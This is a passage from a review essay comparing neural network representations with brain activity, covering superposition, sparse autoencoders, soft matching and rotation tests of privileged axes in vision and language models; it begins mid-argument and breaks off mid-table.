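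Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. People were more likely to recognise those that other networks did recognise. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, cite this as a sign that models sharing invariances with other models are more likely to share them with humans. These results support a limited form of convergence, in which training on a task produces some common invariances and each network adds its own. They are hard to reconcile with strong universality, even among artificial networks.

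It is less clear at which stage of processing people and networks diverge. In *MAME*, a metamer study in which people's responses guided the search for images, high-level features aligned well between people and the network, but low-level features aligned less well. This is surprising because the design of these networks drew on cells in V1. One suggested reason is that the first-layer filters in ResNet50 cover only 7 × 7 pixels and lack coarse patterns.

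### Face units and face areas

Some well-known regions of human cortex respond most to faces, bodies or places, and trained networks develop units with the same preferences. These units may not closely match the brain regions, because a unit can pass the usual test for face selectivity whether it responds only to faces or responds to almost everything and slightly more to faces.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 35 trained networks for selective units, using images that neuroscientists use to find category-selective brain regions. All 35 had such units, whereas none of 20 untrained networks met the same threshold across faces, bodies and scenes. They then compared the units' whole pattern of responses to 515 natural images with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same images.

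Averaged over each region and corrected for noise, responses were very similar across people, with median correlations of 0.98 in the fusiform face area, 0.99 in a body area and 1.01 in a place area. (The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) The best network fell short of these correlations by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. The gaps were larger when Dipani and Ratan Murty compared representational geometry. In many cases, the body area resembled the face area more than the face-selective units did.

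The apparent size of the gap depends on the scoring method. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract covering nine regions, reported median correlations of 0.71 between people and 0.56 for the networks. No network reached the human level in that study either.

They also tried to describe the mismatches. To avoid choosing patterns that occurred by chance, they formed hypotheses using one person and one network, then tested them on seven other people, new images and ten other networks. Several hypotheses held up, though not all. The face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. The body-selective units depended heavily on visible limbs and bare skin. The human place area responded much less when a scene contained people, and this effect was weaker in the scene-selective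 units.

These are strong reasons not to infer a shared feature from a shared label, but they don't show that the networks lack the information found in the brain regions. When Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the category-selective units, the rest of the layer predicted the brain responses about as well as before. The information was spread over many units, as it would be under superposition. Each scan measurement also pools a very large number of cells, so a few cells in the face area could respond just as a network unit does without changing the average much.

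### Texture and form

Even when a network predicts brain activity well, the prediction may depend on the texture of images rather than on overall shape. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people. The study used natural images, images of objects alone, and synthetic textures made from the originals. The network's responses to the textures predicted brain activity just as well as its responses to the originals. If the network's representation of overall shape had been important for the prediction, losing it should have made the prediction worse.

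*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) notes that networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict neural responses better. It accepts networks' high prediction scores as real but attributes them to texture. On this view, the scores don't show that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way.

But the brain may also represent objects partly as textures. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner found that category-selective regions could distinguish categories but could not tell natural images from scrambled versions with matching features. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how the features were arranged. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* extends the question to macaque IT, using objects whose shape, texture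 and pose varied independently. People are very sensitive to how an object's parts fit together, so the contrast is partly between human perception and the recorded regions of cortex. A network could share a texture-like code with these regions and still fail to see objects as people do.

Texture dominates more at some stages of vision than at others. Wang and Ponce found a gradual shift along the visual hierarchy towards images from their more object-like generator, though they caution that their two generators differed in several ways. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared a varied set of networks and found no link between a network's brain score and how human-like its representation of texture was.

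Networks also differ in how they handle shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images built from the same 16 square patches. The patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a network cannot tell the animals apart without using the arrangement. The differences between models on this test suggest that poor use of global form is a property of particular networks, and perhaps not of artificial vision in general.

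### What a failed search can show

High-low frequency detectors would have counted as units without a counterpart in 2021. The mouse cells that loosely resemble them already existed, but nobody had described them. How much a failed search should change our minds depends on how likely it was to succeed if a counterpart existed. Ignoring false matches,

odds after a failed search = odds before × (1 − p),

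where p is the chance of finding a counterpart that exists. Starting from even odds, a search with p = 0.9 lowers the probability of a counterpart to 9%. A search with p = 0.15 lowers it only to 46%.

A sample of cortex can easily miss the cells that respond to a feature if those cells are rare. Suppose one cell in 1,000 responds to a feature, and researchers record 168 cells at random. The chance that they miss every such cell is 0.999¹⁶⁸, or about 85%. If one cell in 100 responds, the chance falls to 18%.

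Predicting units from combinations of cells helps because no single cell has to match a unit, but sampling can still create an asymmetry between systems that represent the same features. A network and a patch of cortex might represent the same 1,000 independent features with equal strength, each mixing them at random across its 1,000 units or cells. All 1,000 units together would then predict every cell perfectly, but a sample of 168 cells would explain, on average, only 16.8% of the variance in a unit. Real responses vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small sample should do better, but the asymmetry doesn't disappear.

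The comparison between monkeys only partly answers this objection. If researchers sample two monkeys in the same way, each monkey's cells should predict the other's about equally well, whether or not the samples miss a lot. The level of the prediction scores is more informative. If one monkey's recorded cells predict another monkey's cells well and a network's units badly, the units must vary in ways that neither sample captures. Unrecorded cells could still vary in those ways, especially if the electrodes were in similar places in both monkeys.

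The choice of images also matters, because ten kinds of object cannot reveal every feature that a cell or unit responds to. Noise makes this worse, because researchers often discard cells with unreliable responses. Kostousov and colleagues kept only sites whose responses in two halves of the data correlated above 0.7. This is sensible for measuring prediction, but a cell that responds to something missing from the images may barely change its firing across them, and so look unreliable.

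A linear map can also fail where a match exists. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, 2025) trained copies of an AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. In the middle layers, a linear map from one copy to another was only moderately accurate. The cause was the activation function, the step that turns each unit's summed input into its output. The copies were almost linearly related before this step and less so after it. Undoing the step, fitting the map and applying the step again gave much better predictions. This error could lower scores in both directions, so it doesn't explain the asymmetry on its own. But it is a reason not to treat an unexplained part of a unit as a feature the other system lacks.

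### Differences within cortex

Anyone claiming that cortex lacks a feature also has to specify which animal's cortex they mean. Edge-like Gabor filters are the textbook match between networks and brains, but they describe V1 better in macaques than in mice. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used models of mouse cells to generate the images that should excite them most. Many of these images had complex structures, while the equivalent images for macaque V1 were mostly Gabor-like. When they tested mouse cells with small patches of moving stripes, a cell's preferred angle could differ by up to 90 degrees between parts of its receptive field.

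Fu and colleagues suggest that complex selectivity appears earlier in the visual pathway in mice. An early network unit with no counterpart in macaque V1 might therefore have one in mouse V1 or in a later area of the macaque, which a search of one area in one species cannot rule out.

Searching only for the images that excite a cell most can also miss features that the cell carries. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from 453 cells in macaque V1 and 394 in V4. They trained digital twins of the cells and used them to predict responses to 1.2 million images. For each cell, they examined the images predicted to produce the weakest responses as well as the strongest.

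Many cells fired at an appreciable rate even when the monkey saw a grey screen. Such a cell can signal one feature by firing more and another by firing less. For 281 of the 315 cells in the larger group that Karantzas and colleagues tested, the least exciting images resembled each other more than random images did. In recordings, the test image that the twin predicted would produce the weakest response usually took firing below its resting level. Karantzas and colleagues found the same type of coding in mouse cortex, so "this cell detects X" is an incomplete description in both species.

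The first unit of network B in the earlier example behaves like this. If it were a cell, the curve and fur units in network A would each match it only partly. Someone looking for one-to-one matches may conclude that both units lack a counterpart, although the cell carries information about both features.

This doesn't undermine Muzellec and Kar's result, because a linear map can give a cell a negative weight. It is a bigger problem for studies that compare only the strongest responses. The digital twins were accurate enough to include for 98% of the V1 cells but only 52% of the V4 cells, so the response preferences of nearly half the V4 sample remain poorly described.

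### How much animals differ from one another

No two animals have identical brains, so it is unreasonable to expect a network to match a brain perfectly. Feather and colleagues propose a more reasonable standard, the NeuroAI Turing test. A model passes if it differs from an animal no more than animals differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal activity.

For internal activity, researchers choose a measure of distance M and calculate two sets of distances,

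D(animals) = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)} and D(model) = {M(Xₘ, Xᵢ)},

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are recordings from two different animals and Xₘ is the model's activity for the same stimuli. They then run a statistical test to see whether the two sets come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test finds no difference and its distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the distances between animals.

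By this standard, some networks already seem close to matching the brain. Feather and colleagues report that on common datasets from macaque IT and mouse visual cortex, models reach about 90% of the level at which one animal predicts another. They fall much further short in a frontal area of the monkey brain and in human hearing. But a high score for predicting cells from units doesn't show whether a network has surplus units, which have no counterpart in the brain. The study of category-selective regions also used the between-person standard and found a clear gap, even though networks predict those regions well when researchers combine many units.

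Failing to find a difference counts towards a pass on this test, which is a weakness because real differences are harder to detect with few animals or noisy recordings. Poor data can also make animals look less alike than they are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking how agreement between animals changes with more cells, images and repetitions. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolations suggested that agreement would approach 1.0 as the number of recorded cells grew. Sparse recordings can therefore make a network look more brain-like than it is on this test, but less brain-like than it is in reverse prediction.

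Thobani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice of map. They look for the strictest kind of map that still predicts one animal accurately from another, then use it in both directions between animals and models. In human brain scans, various networks predicted the brain about equally well, but the brain predicted some networks better than others. A network trained to place units with similar responses near each other did better than networks trained without that constraint. The surplus therefore varies with how engineers build and train a network, though Thobani and colleagues have not yet worked out how sampling few cells affects predictions from brain to network.

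One strict method pairs individual units or cells. In a comparison of methods across 31 mice, it was the worst at predicting one animal's responses from the others', and it also did poorly between people. Small samples probably explain some of the failure in mice. Even so, a network unit can lack a match in a mouse for the same reasons that a cell from another mouse would.

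## The view that single units are the wrong thing to compare

A unit or cell may have no match because the samples are small. People who think single units are the wrong thing to compare give another reason, which would apply even if experimenters could record every cell. Each unit or cell may carry a mixture of features, and two systems with the same features need not mix them in the same way. In that case, a unit without a match shows only that the mixtures differ. A match isn't very informative either, because the feature may just happen to have a unit or cell to itself in both systems.

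### How mixing lowers a matching score

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, put this argument into algebra. Suppose two systems see the same images and represent the same *F* features. A table Z has one row per image and one column per feature. Each system has *N* units, and a matrix A holds the weight of every feature in every unit. The responses of the two systems are

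Y_a = Z A_a and Y_b = Z A_b.

Under superposition, *F* is larger than *N*. Longon and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated and scale them so that ZᵀZ is the identity matrix. They also centre each unit's responses on zero and scale them to the same size. The correlations between the units of one system and those of the other are then the entries of

Y_aᵀY_b = A_aᵀ ZᵀZ A_b = A_aᵀA_b.

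Because Z no longer appears, the best one-to-one matching score (the average correlation when every unit has the best available partner) depends only on how the two systems mix their features. It reaches 1 only if both use the same set of mixtures.

In the simplest example, one system gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes three features equally in each unit. With seven features and seven units, unit 1 of the second system carries features 1, 2 and 3, unit 2 carries 2, 3 and 4, and so on round to unit 7, which carries 7, 1 and 2. Each weight is 1/√3, so a unit's correlation with any of its three features is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and no way of pairing units across the two systems gives a higher correlation. A linear map can still recover every feature from the second system, because its seven units give seven equations in seven unknowns with exactly one solution.

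If each unit mixes *n* features equally, the best match has a correlation of 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten features and 0.10 for a hundred. Correlations can also fall when neither system mixes much. If one system groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, each unit shares one feature with its best partner and their correlation is 0.5.

### Soft matching

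One-to-one pairing requires systems of equal size, and a network layer and a sample of cortex rarely have the same number of elements. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, got around this by allowing partial matches. They compare the problem to moving goods between warehouses. Each of the N_a units in one system holds 1/N_a of the goods, each of the N_b units in the other needs 1/N_b, and a plan P lists how much goes from each unit to each other unit. The soft-matching score is the average correlation under the best plan,

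s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* and unit *j*, no entry of P is negative, each row of P sums to 1/N_a and each column to 1/N_b. When the systems have equal numbers of units, this gives the same answer as the best one-to-one pairing.

Under a simpler rule, which pairs each unit with its most similar partner and lets several units share one, a large system would look similar to almost anything. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a match for every unit in both. Each small network scores 1 against the large one under the simpler rule, but 0.5 under soft matching, because half of the large network's units have no good partner. Soft matching therefore takes surplus units into account, unlike ordinary predictions of brain activity.

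### Separating the features before matching

If mixing hides shared features, undoing the mixing should raise the score. Longon and colleagues first tried this on very small networks. They generated data with 64 known features, each absent 90% of the time, and trained pairs of networks, differing only in random seed, to compress the data into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct it. Since the features were known, they could tell from the weights which ones each unit carried. They compared these weights for the features that both networks had kept, and almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5.

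They then trained an SAE on each network and matched the SAEs' features instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the 16-unit and 32-unit pairs, and it approached 1 for the 32-unit pair, where both networks had kept nearly all 64 features. The score fell for the 8-unit pair, and Longon and colleagues suspect that those two networks had kept too few features in common. If they are right, the fall is reassuring, because a method that raised the score for every pair of networks could not test for shared features.

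Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized network, so the test there is less direct. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of ViT-B/16s, a transformer for images, again with different seeds. In the transformer, separating the features improved matching at both depths they tested, but more at the deeper one. In ResNet50, it improved matching in a deep layer and worsened it in an intermediate layer. They suggest that the simpler features at intermediate depths may already be fairly separate, in which case an SAE's errors hurt matching more than further separation helps it.

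If that is right, the objection to comparing units is weaker for early vision than for face-selective units and comparisons with IT, and it was reasonable to look for cells that resemble the high-low frequency detectors.

Unlike one-to-one matching, linear regression requires separating the features of only the system that makes the predictions, because a linear map can recombine them to fit the system it predicts. When Longon and colleagues did this, one network's SAE features generally predicted another network's units better than the first network's units did. Using SAE features for both networks usually made predictions worse, probably because the errors of the two SAEs added up.

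They applied the one-sided version to scans of people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. In one person, replacing ResNet50's units with SAE features improved the prediction of higher visual cortex by 13.9%, and doing the same for the transformer improved it by 3.5%. Three other people showed similar patterns.

These gains fit the view that superposition hides shared features, but there are other possible explanations. An SAE's features outnumber the units and are a nonlinear function of them, which could improve the regression's predictions. In their tests between networks, Longon and colleagues controlled for the extra dimensions by comparing trained SAEs with random ones, but they acknowledge that a trained SAE may construct new representations instead of separating existing ones. The brain test also only used networks to predict the brain, which they already did well. It leaves open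 whether cells could predict the units that Muzellec and Kar called unique if someone first separated the features in those units.

### Why geometry is not a safe alternative

One might respond by giving up on units and comparing representational geometry instead. But Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition lowers geometric scores too. The inner products between a system's responses depend on

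H = AAᵀ,

a table of how much each pair of features overlaps in the units. Rotating the axes leaves H unchanged. Compression does not, because when features outnumber units, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Some unrelated features then overlap, and which ones do can vary from system to system. For uncorrelated features and many images, two standard measures of geometric similarity both come to approximately

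Tr(H_a H_b) / √(Tr(H_a²) Tr(H_b²)),

where Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries.

If the two systems mix the same features at random and independently, and *N* is much smaller than *F*, the score is about *N*/*F*. For example, two systems that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score only about 0.1. Linear regression gives a similarly low score. Recording only some of a system's cells causes a similar loss, but here every unit is recorded.

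Both systems may still contain the features despite the low score. A result from signal processing called compressed sensing guarantees that the features can be recovered if few are active at once and the mixing approximately preserves distances. With *k* of *F* features active, the number of units required grows roughly as *k* ln(*F*/*k*). This is 46 for 10 active features out of 1,000, so a layer with a few hundred units could be enough. Recovery has to be nonlinear, which is why a linear map misses features that a method like an SAE might find.

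In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that two systems with only some features in common could score as more similar than two with identical features, if the identical pair compressed their features more heavily. So the networks that score as most similar to a brain may not be the ones that share the most features with it. This is a serious problem for using such scores to test universality.

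It is less clear how much compression affects real comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested pairs of pretrained vision models, including DINO, which learns without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. In most cases, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. But they trained the SAEs jointly and rewarded them for reconstructing each model from the other's features, so the training partly optimized for this result. They did not test brain recordings. Their formulas also don't cover measures based on nearest neighbours, like the one Huh and colleagues used, which compression may distort less.

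### Whether SAEs find the same features twice

Comparing features instead of units helps only if researchers can identify the features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for this, but two SAEs trained on the same network often produce different sets of features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from the same layer, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs as well as possible, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the weights that write it back. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With about 131,000 features per SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With about 33,000 features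 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a feature can be interpretable without belonging to the network itself. Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, and agreement also depended on the type of SAE. An older design that penalises total activity agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used TopK SAEs.

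When SAE features from a network are compared with SAE features from a brain, agreement between SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds has to serve as a ceiling, much as agreement between animals does for recordings. If two such SAEs share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between the network and the brain is no evidence that the network and the brain differ.

The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same language model. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others mostly duplicated what was already there, sometimes by combining several existing features. Because an SAE is trained to use few features at a time, a large one may represent a blue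 square with a single "blue square" feature where a small one uses "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions that a first one had found. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, but even this partial breakdown means that whether a feature has a counterpart can depend on how finely the features are divided. The 1/√n problem also applies here. A direction that combines three unrelated features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of them and would fail Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

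A more recent study makes the disagreement look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, by a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for the difference in firing, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstructions and to the language model's predictions.

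The unstable features also occupied similar regions of the activity space in different SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region. This supports comparing groups of features, and comparing the stable features individually. It also means some features may have no uniquely correct direction, so looking for their one-to-one counterparts would be a mistake for the same reason that looking for matching units is. These studies all used language models, so the figures may differ for vision.

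### Superposition in cortex

Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as one kind of distributed representation. Many brain cells respond to several unrelated features, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. That alone doesn't settle the question, because a population of cells can mix features without storing more features than it has cells, as network B did in the first section's example. To demonstrate superposition in cortex, researchers would have to show that the features outnumber the cells that carry them.

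In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether directions across many cells are easier to interpret than single cells. They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They then used an image-comparison network, in place of human judges, to measure how similar the images that most excited each direction were. The directions were more interpretable than individual sites in responses from 449 sites in macaque IT, and the same was true for 159 cells from a face area. An earlier analysis of those 159 cells had emphasised how well single cells line up with interpretable properties of faces, but the directions lined up better.

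Klindt and colleagues also compared brain scans from eight people, in which the basic unit of measurement is a voxel, a small cube of tissue. Directions across voxels matched better than single voxels did, both between people and between one person's scanning sessions. One would expect this if brains share features but spread them differently. But combining many noisy voxels averages out some of the noise, which could make directions more reproducible whatever they represent.

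Klindt and colleagues found that directions were more interpretable than units even in untrained networks, so a gain in interpretability is not specific to learned features either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem in language models, where interpretability scores do not separate trained models from random ones. The IT result therefore shows that single cells are not the most interpretable axes, but it does not show that cortex learned to pack features into superposition.

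*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs directly on brain scans. It tested about 1,300 visual concepts, such as open mouths or hands holding objects, and counted a concept as found if the images that most strongly evoked at least one pattern of brain activity showed that concept. With measured scans alone, SAEs found an average of 104 concepts per person, compared with 42 for single voxels. Three older methods of finding directions found 20 or fewer, so the choice of directions matters. An SAE also supplies many patterns, each of which is another chance to match a concept.

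Many of the same concepts were found in different people's brains. In a body-selective area, 84% of concepts were consistent across pairs of people and 61% across all eight, both more than expected by chance. In some other areas, including one that responds to faces, the overlap was not significantly above chance. These results don't show how single cells encode features, because each voxel pools so many cells that it would mix features even if every cell carried only one.

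SAEs may not be the best tool for linking network features to brains. *Prototypes of the Mind* (November 2026) represents images with a set of visual prototypes and reports that these predict brain scans better than features from an SAE trained on the vision model DINOv3. It also reports that the prototypes most important for a brain area have more coherent meanings. If another method separates the features better, low scores with SAE features may be partly due to the SAE.

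### What would count against the view

Someone who holds this view can explain away any mismatch. If a unit matches no single cell, its feature may still correspond to a direction in the activity of many cells. If no direction matches, the cortex may be compressing its features, or the sparse autoencoder may have divided them badly. Each explanation is possible, but someone who accepts all of them in advance is no longer testing whether networks and brains share features.

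These objections don't apply to some of the evidence for divergence. The experiments with model metamers, for instance, don't compare units with cells. Muzellec and Kar's linear maps can undo ordinary mixing, so only compression or limited sampling could still hide shared features from them. And if each brain compressed features in its own random way, one monkey's cells should predict another monkey's about as badly as they predict a network's units. If they predict the other monkey's cells better, a defender of the view would have to say that monkeys share an arrangement that networks lack. That may be true, since monkeys have similar genes and development, but it needs separate evidence.

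A fairer test would use SAEs to separate a network's features, then keep those that reappear across training seeds and affect the network's output when removed. Researchers would then try to recover each feature from recorded cells, with a method that allows for compression in cortex. They would also need to show that the same method can recover features of one animal's activity from another animal's cells. If the method worked between animals but failed for a large share of the network's stable features, that would be strong evidence against the idea that mixing explains the mismatches. If the units that cells could not predict were made up mostly of features that cells can predict, that would support the idea. The test would still be incomplete, because SAEs leave part of a network's activity unexplained.

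The claim that units are arbitrary mixtures is easier to test. Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of individual units recurs more than expected by chance, even in deep layers. This is evidence against the claim, because native axes would not be privileged if units were arbitrary mixtures.

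## Whether individual axes recur across networks and brains

A more direct test of that claim is to rotate a network's axes at random and check whether they still match another system's axes as well as before. The three positions lead to different predictions.

An earlier study, *Convergent Learning* (2015) by Li, Yosinski and colleagues, compared independently trained networks and found mixed evidence that units recur. As Yamins and Nayebi summarise the results, the networks learned some individually similar features, but elsewhere they shared a small subspace and divided it along different axes.

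*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers which changes to a layer's activity leave the network's accuracy intact. The simplest case is a two-layer network with no activation function. For any rotation Q, its output is

y = W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x,

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The hidden layer's axes can point anywhere, as long as the next set of weights undoes the rotation, so nothing in the computation singles out the native axes. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Even where features line up with units as a result, which Elhage and colleagues note they often don't, two networks could reserve their units for different features. One therefore has to compare systems to find out whether axes recur.

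### The rotation test

Khosla and colleagues developed a procedure for this, which de Varda and colleagues later applied to language models. It works as follows.

1. Show both systems the same inputs and record the response of every unit.
2. Using some of the inputs, pair each unit in the target system with the source unit whose responses correlate most strongly with its own, whether positively or negatively.
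3. Keep those pairs and measure their correlations on the remaining inputs. The average over all target units is the score.
4. Rotate the source system's axes at random, which leaves every distance between its responses unchanged, then pair and score again.
5. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score.

The third step uses fresh inputs because the best of several hundred candidates will seem to match well partly by luck. The procedure gives scores for random, native and optimal axes. If the native score is no better than the random one, the native axes are arbitrary. If it equals the optimal score, no other axes would match the target better, and de Varda and colleagues call the native axes fully canonical.

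Suppose two systems represent the same 1,000 independent features with equal strength, and each gives every feature its own unit. The score on the native axes is 1. After a random rotation, every source axis blends all 1,000 features, and the best partner for a target unit has a correlation of only about 0.11. Real scores fall much less, partly because real activity varies far more in some directions than in others. If a few shared directions dominate, almost any rotated axis includes them and matches moderately well.

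### Vision and hearing

In work released in 2024 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Khosla and colleagues ran the test on several types of brain recording and on convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. Native axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense.

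De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of perceptual cortex and convolutional networks come much closer to the optimal score than those of language models do.

The match between brains and networks is the most relevant part for universality. Faces, places and food matter to people but not to networks, so their importance alone does not explain why both prefer the same axes. Khosla and colleagues point to efficiency instead. They found that the privileged axes need fewer active neurons, require less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. If efficiency is why the axes recur, they depend on hardware limits as well as on the world, as with grid cells.

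In brain scans, a native axis is a voxel rather than a cell. Agreement between people's voxels is evidence that axes recur at the scale of small patches of cortex, but it is weaker evidence about whether any single cell has a counterpart in another brain.

Comparing axes can also reveal differences that comparisons of geometry miss. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) introduces an axis-sensitive measure and finds that standard vision networks match the ventral visual stream, which handles object recognition, better than they match the dorsal or lateral streams. Measures of geometry separated the three streams less clearly. Khosla and colleagues similarly report that axis alignment distinguishes models that fit the brain about equally well on standard metrics.

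In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small networks to sort photographs into the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset. During training, they also pushed each network to either maximize or minimize its soft-matching score with one layer of a reference network. At every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference was larger at deeper layers.

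This fits with some axes suiting the task better, but the soft-matching score also responds to population-level differences. The networks pushed away from the reference may have done worse because they had to avoid a good representation, whatever its axes. An experiment that held the geometry fixed and changed only the axes would be more convincing.

### Language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 627 sentences and averaged each unit's activity over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each sentence. They left out the first token and some final ones, such as punctuation, because activity there was often orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and inflated the scores.

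They first compared Pythia-160M with the other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The copy matched better than any other model, at 0.30, but its score fell by a similar amount under rotation. Axis recurrence therefore doesn't seem to depend on a shared architecture.

For the brain comparison, the researchers used scans of people reading the same sentences. From the language network, a set of left frontal and temporal regions, they kept only the voxels that were most selective for language and most reliable. They held out whole passages because neighbouring sentences share a topic and the scanner signal changes slowly. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

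Finally, they used interpretable properties of language as the target. In some tests this was whether a sentence or word form was well formed, and in others it was a human rating of a word, such as how pleasant its meaning is.

| Target | Native score minus random score | Comparisons in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
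| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

These effects are very small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a unit's variance, and 0.25 for about 6%. In the brain comparison, the best-matched native unit accounts for about 0.5% of a voxel's variance or less, and the best rotated axis for about 0.3%. Scans are noisy and the test allows only one unit per voxel, so these figures understate how well a whole model predicts the brain. But the matches are too weak to expect to find a counterpart in cortex for a single unit in one of these models.

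The effect's consistency is more persuasive than its size, but the 12 models are not independent pieces of evidence. Four are versions of GPT-2, three are versions of Mamba, and every comparison between models in the table involves Pythia-160M.

The training experiment avoids that last problem. De Varda and colleagues took pairs of Pythia models in five sizes and tested them at 29 points during training. The two models in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. Before training, the advantage of native axes averaged 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the end it had reached 0.014, with increases in all five sizes. Much of the growth came late, after about 60 billion tokens, and it continued to the last checkpoint. So the models learn most of this advantage, and longer training might increase it.

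The native axes also concentrate information. When the researchers fitted a linear readout for each property, it put more of its weight on a few units than it did after any random rotation of the axes. Those units can still respond to several unrelated things, because the test only requires each one to carry more information about the property than a random mixture of units would.

The best rotation, however, beat the native axes for every model on every target. The gap was large when the target was another model or a linguistic property, and smaller when it was the brain. A single rotation worked about as well for all the linguistic tests as a separate rotation for each. A layer with hundreds of axes has room for a separate axis for each property, which makes this result less surprising. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes are "partially canonical", and for language models I would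 stress "partially".

### Why a hard task might fix the axes

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical explanation for recurring axes. It builds on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Yamins had proposed informally: the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions will be. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues that fit this pattern, in which harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more similar across random seeds, even as their weights became more different.

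The proof depends on the kink in the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the earlier example, network A has a curve unit and a fur unit, and network B has the same features rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose the values can now be negative as well as positive, and every unit has a ReLU. If the fur value stays at 1 while the curve value rises, the outputs are as follows.

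| Curve value | A, unit 1 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
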